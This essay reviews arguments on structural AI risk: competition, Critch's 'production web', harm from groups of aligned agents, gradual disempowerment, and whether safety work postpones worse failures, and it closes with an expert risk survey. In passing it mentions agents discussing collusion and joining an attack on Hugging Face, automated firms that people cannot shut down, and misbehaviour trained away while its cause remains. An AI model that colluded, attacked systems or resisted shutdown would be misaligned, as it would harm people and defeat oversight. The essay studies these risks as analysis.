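AI can also change the conditions in which people make decisions, and so cause harm even when it works as intended. Some historians think railways contributed to the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. An AI system that could find an enemy's missile submarines might have a similar effect. A country that relied on its submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack could no longer be sure of doing so, and might strike first in a crisis. No AI system would need to take part in the fighting.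 Training the system to do what its owner wanted would not prevent such a war, because the owner wanted it to find submarines.

Critics reply that "structural risk" is too vague to guide decisions. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Whittlestone and a co-author broadly agree with Zwetsloot and Dafoe but found that people used the term for different things. They recommend treating structure as a perspective on any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures. They attribute the Uber crash partly to incompetence and partly to incentives. In the discussion that followed, one of the two concluded that failures are often a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

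The word "structural" also affects whom people blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, defends talk of structural risk because without it people may think that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook their incentives to be less careful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "structural" can sound as if nobody was at fault, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tries to make the idea more precise by dividing structural risks into prior causes in social structures, prior causes in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops.

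The objection about vagueness does not defeat this version of the argument, because an investigator can ask what incentives people faced without deciding which risks are structural. But it supports using structural measures alongside technical ones, not instead of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that technical changes are insufficient. Their view would be weaker if researchers compared similar AI projects and found that those under commercial or military pressure had serious failures no more often than the rest.

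### Harm that does not depend on who acts

A stronger version of the argument is that some processes lead to the same result whichever people, companies or AI systems carry out the steps. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the harmless example of a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there no matter who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Keeping one person away from the restaurant can be harder than persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

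Critch thinks competition to produce more could work in the same way. In his main story, the "production web", companies buy software that automates management. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The automated companies trade with one another faster than regulators can follow, and supply people with plentiful cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need to survive.

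Critch then changes the details. In one variation, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, governments demand regular reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Humanity dies out in every version because competition keeps rewarding faster production. These stories explain the idea but are not evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

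One reply is that competition can cause harm only through particular events. Some system has to take the water, and whatever was supposed to stop it has to fail. In another of Critch's stories, two countries threaten to annihilate each other if attacked, and both use AI to detect attacks. One detection system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone, whether the system retaliates automatically or a human gives the order. The policy of answering threats with threats is an essential cause, but so is the malfunction, and Critch accepts that more reliable detection could make such a war less likely.

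How much a technical measure helps depends on how many developers adopt it. If ten companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. Making one company perfectly safe reduces this only to about 17%, and if that company loses its customers to a careless newcomer, the chance returns to 18%. A training method that halved the danger at all ten would reduce it to just under 10%. Critch's argument is therefore strong against restraining a single company or AI system, but much weaker against a method that everyone uses. Competition still matters, because companies may reject a method that slows them down.

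Critch says that working on individual AI systems and reducing competitive pressure are complementary and "arguably necessary". In the production web story, training produces the companies' true aims, which are opaque, so better alignment could change what happens. He also thinks some agent-agnostic processes could protect people, such as competition between regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

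This version is hard to test, because a defender can always say that a disaster that hasn't happened is still to come. A fair test needs a prediction, for example that when one company withholds a dangerous capability, another developer will offer it within a year. In hacking, open-weight models have so far followed the leading closed ones within months, which fits that prediction. If restraint by one or two companies regularly kept a capability unavailable to everyone for years, that would count against Critch.

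### Aligned systems that cause harm together

The armed countries and the production web both involve systems that malfunction or pursue the wrong aims. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even aligned systems can cause harm as a group. Armstrong and colleagues' race between two teams shows how this could happen. Each team serves its own interests by cutting safety until the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's AI adviser could recommend this cut while serving its team faithfully.

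Großmann cites four studies of interacting agents:

- Shen and colleagues built organisations from AI models trained to follow the principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The organisations achieved business goals better than single models did, but scored worse on ethical criteria.
- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them communicate privately. This could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group, though agents that discussed colluding did not always do it.
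- Bajaj and colleagues changed only the order in which agents interacted, and this could substantially alter the group's decisions.
- De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position, and found that conformity could push a whole population towards the opposite one.

Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment in different ways, and that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Faults in the individual agents could therefore explain some of the results. The same uncertainty applies to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They influenced one another, but each also joined an attack that it could have refused.

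Harm can also come from feedback between a system and the world. Großmann describes a study of software that tells police where to patrol. When police go to an area, they observe more crime there. The software learns from those observations and sends more police, who observe still more crime. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Someone who checked a single recommendation might see nothing wrong with it.

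The most hopeful reply is that aligned systems could help people cooperate. In the two-team race, both teams would do better if both took every precaution. An aligned system would tell them this, and might help them write an agreement and check that both kept it. But the teams would still have to trust its advice and have a way to punish cheating. Großmann would add that aligning the two teams with each other does not settle how they will treat everyone else, so the same problem recurs between the two teams and other groups.

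Großmann concludes that alignment should complement political and institutional measures, and that people should not wait for a complete technical solution before making society more resilient. His argument is persuasive against the idea that a developer can establish safety by testing one model on its own. It is a weaker reason to move away from technical work, because designing and testing groups of agents is technical work too. His argument would be much weaker if agents that passed strict individual tests also behaved well in large groups over long periods.

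### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control gradually, without any one system seizing power, which Jan Kulveit and his co-authors call gradual disempowerment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that this could happen. Economies, states and cultures need human labour, thought and consent, so people can influence them by striking, choosing what to buy and voting. As AI replaces people in these roles, that influence may weaken.

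Suppose a company's board requires its AI chief executive to consult it every week. A rival board drops its weekly meetings and its company starts winning contracts, so the first board drops them too. Both boards would prefer that everyone keep the meetings, but a company that was the only one to keep them would lose contracts. Both boards now have less control, even though no AI system has disobeyed an instruction.

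Some alignment researchers object that a catastrophe of this kind would still require badly misaligned systems. They would call an AI system misaligned if it took its owners' resources and would not return them, or if it took actions it knew would lead to its owners' deaths. Honest systems would warn boards and governments where events were heading. The leaders of a few powerful countries could then force companies to slow down, and would have a strong motive to do so because their own lives would be at stake. Governments already regulate companies over much smaller dangers, and the nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another.

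This is a good reason to think alignment would reduce the danger, but alignment may not remove it. AI systems could be excellent at business but bad at forecasting political dangers, and leaders who relied on them might not notice the difference. Even with an accurate warning, leaders could fail to agree on who should slow down first. If people lose control in small steps, no single step may seem serious enough to justify an emergency agreement.

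Much depends on how far keeping people in charge slows a company's growth. Suppose companies start at the same size and grow in proportion to the share of income they reinvest. Fully automated companies reinvest 99%, while one company reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. By the time the automated companies have grown 10,000-fold, the other has grown about 6,900-fold and is still more than two-thirds of their size. People would have plenty of time to agree on rules. But if waiting for human approval makes the company grow at half its rivals' rate, it will have grown only 100-fold and be a hundredth of their size.

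Nobody knows which example is closer to the truth, so gradual disempowerment remains a serious possibility, and we cannot estimate how fast it would happen. Organisations could produce useful evidence by running drills in which staff take decisions back from AI systems. The argument would be much weaker if heavily automated organisations could do this quickly and at little cost, and could keep that ability while staying competitive.

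### Safety measures that postpone a larger failure

Safety work could make matters worse if it let people build more powerful systems before anything went badly wrong. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. The chalk will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her only means that she will fall from a greater height. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

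1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the outcome worse.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible. They do not object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these do not obviously make the instruments more dangerous later.

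They consider three kinds of reply and are sceptical of all of them: safety might improve faster than the danger grows, society might limit the damage from a failure, or the consequences after the first failure might matter more. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead.

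The reply about later consequences is the most damaging. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate it with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, the first attack will be on the town and will kill fifteen times as many people, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. They answer that an AI catastrophe is less certain than these attacks, and that an early disaster might make a later one less likely.

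The argument therefore depends on how much people would learn from an early disaster. Suppose a small failure would kill 20,000 people and a later one would kill 2 million. With no safety measure, the small failure happens, and there is a 30% chance that people learn enough from it to prevent the large one. The expected number of deaths is 20,000 + 0.7 × 2 million, or 1.42 million. Now suppose a safety measure is certain to prevent the small failure and has some chance of preventing the large one.

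| Chance that the safety measure prevents the large failure | Expected deaths with the measure | Expected deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 million | 1.42 million |
| 40% | 1.2 million | 1.42 million |

In this example, the measure does harm only if it suppresses the early failure but does little about the later one. A company might do this by training away the misbehaviour its tests reveal without correcting the cause. A method that kept working in more capable models would not have this problem. The comparison with the climber is also misleading, because her first fall ends the climb, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face interrupted AI development for only weeks.

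Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, develop faster and cause a catastrophe sooner. They give no evidence of how large this effect would be. In Gan's model of a race, companies respond to a higher safety requirement by doing more research on stronger models, but this cancels only part of the requirement's benefit.

Structural measures wouldn't necessarily do better than work on AI systems, even if developers turn part of every safety gain into speed. A law that prevented small failures by requiring audits could also let AI become more powerful before the first large failure. Measures that limit how powerful AI becomes avoid this problem, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware. But these may be among the hardest measures to get adopted.

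Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that within a country, the biggest obstacle to structural measures is usually that regulators lack resources and expertise. Between countries, there is also no higher authority to impose a rule. They point out that governments have sometimes succeeded anyway, as with the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Still, because of these obstacles, a structural cause can be less useful to work on over the next year than faults in AI systems, even if it contributes more to the danger than any of them.

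The claim that safety work does more harm than good is not convincing without evidence that the lessons people learn from small disasters prevent more harm than safety measures do. The weaker claim that companies use some of the benefit of safety work to move faster is much more plausible. It would be in doubt if companies whose models became safer did not release them sooner or give them more freedom to act than before.

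### Which risks experts rank highest

Expert opinion gives some support to the first premise, that conditions such as competition cause much of the risk. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

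The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. They spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The experts did this once assuming no additional AI-specific measures and once assuming "pragmatic" ones.

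| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics, which covers races between AI developers or states, tied for the highest average severity, but the experts gave it a lower chance of catastrophe than the three other risks in the table. These differences are uncertain because the 95% interval for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with the intervals for the others.

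The averages also hide sharp disagreements among experts over how likely catastrophic harm was. When each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues note that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

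The ranking compares causes with their effects. A race between companies causes mass death only if it leads to something else, such as the release of a system with dangerous capabilities, which the ranking lists as a separate risk. An expert who expected that sequence could reasonably give both risks a high score. The scores therefore cannot show how much danger would remain if the race ended, or if it continued with safe systems.

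The ratings in the last column do not measure leverage, so they don't show that competition is also the best place to act. Pragmatic measures cut its chance of catastrophe by more than half, compared with a bit less than half for dangerous capabilities. But the survey did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set, and it did not cover what they would cost.

For most risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, so they did not favour one end of the causal chain. Saeri and colleagues argue that a safeguard in one model can reduce many risks at once, but also that competition gives developers reasons to be less careful and to press for weaker regulation. They did not ask which measures would work, and they propose a separate Delphi study of how effective and practical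 different measures would be.
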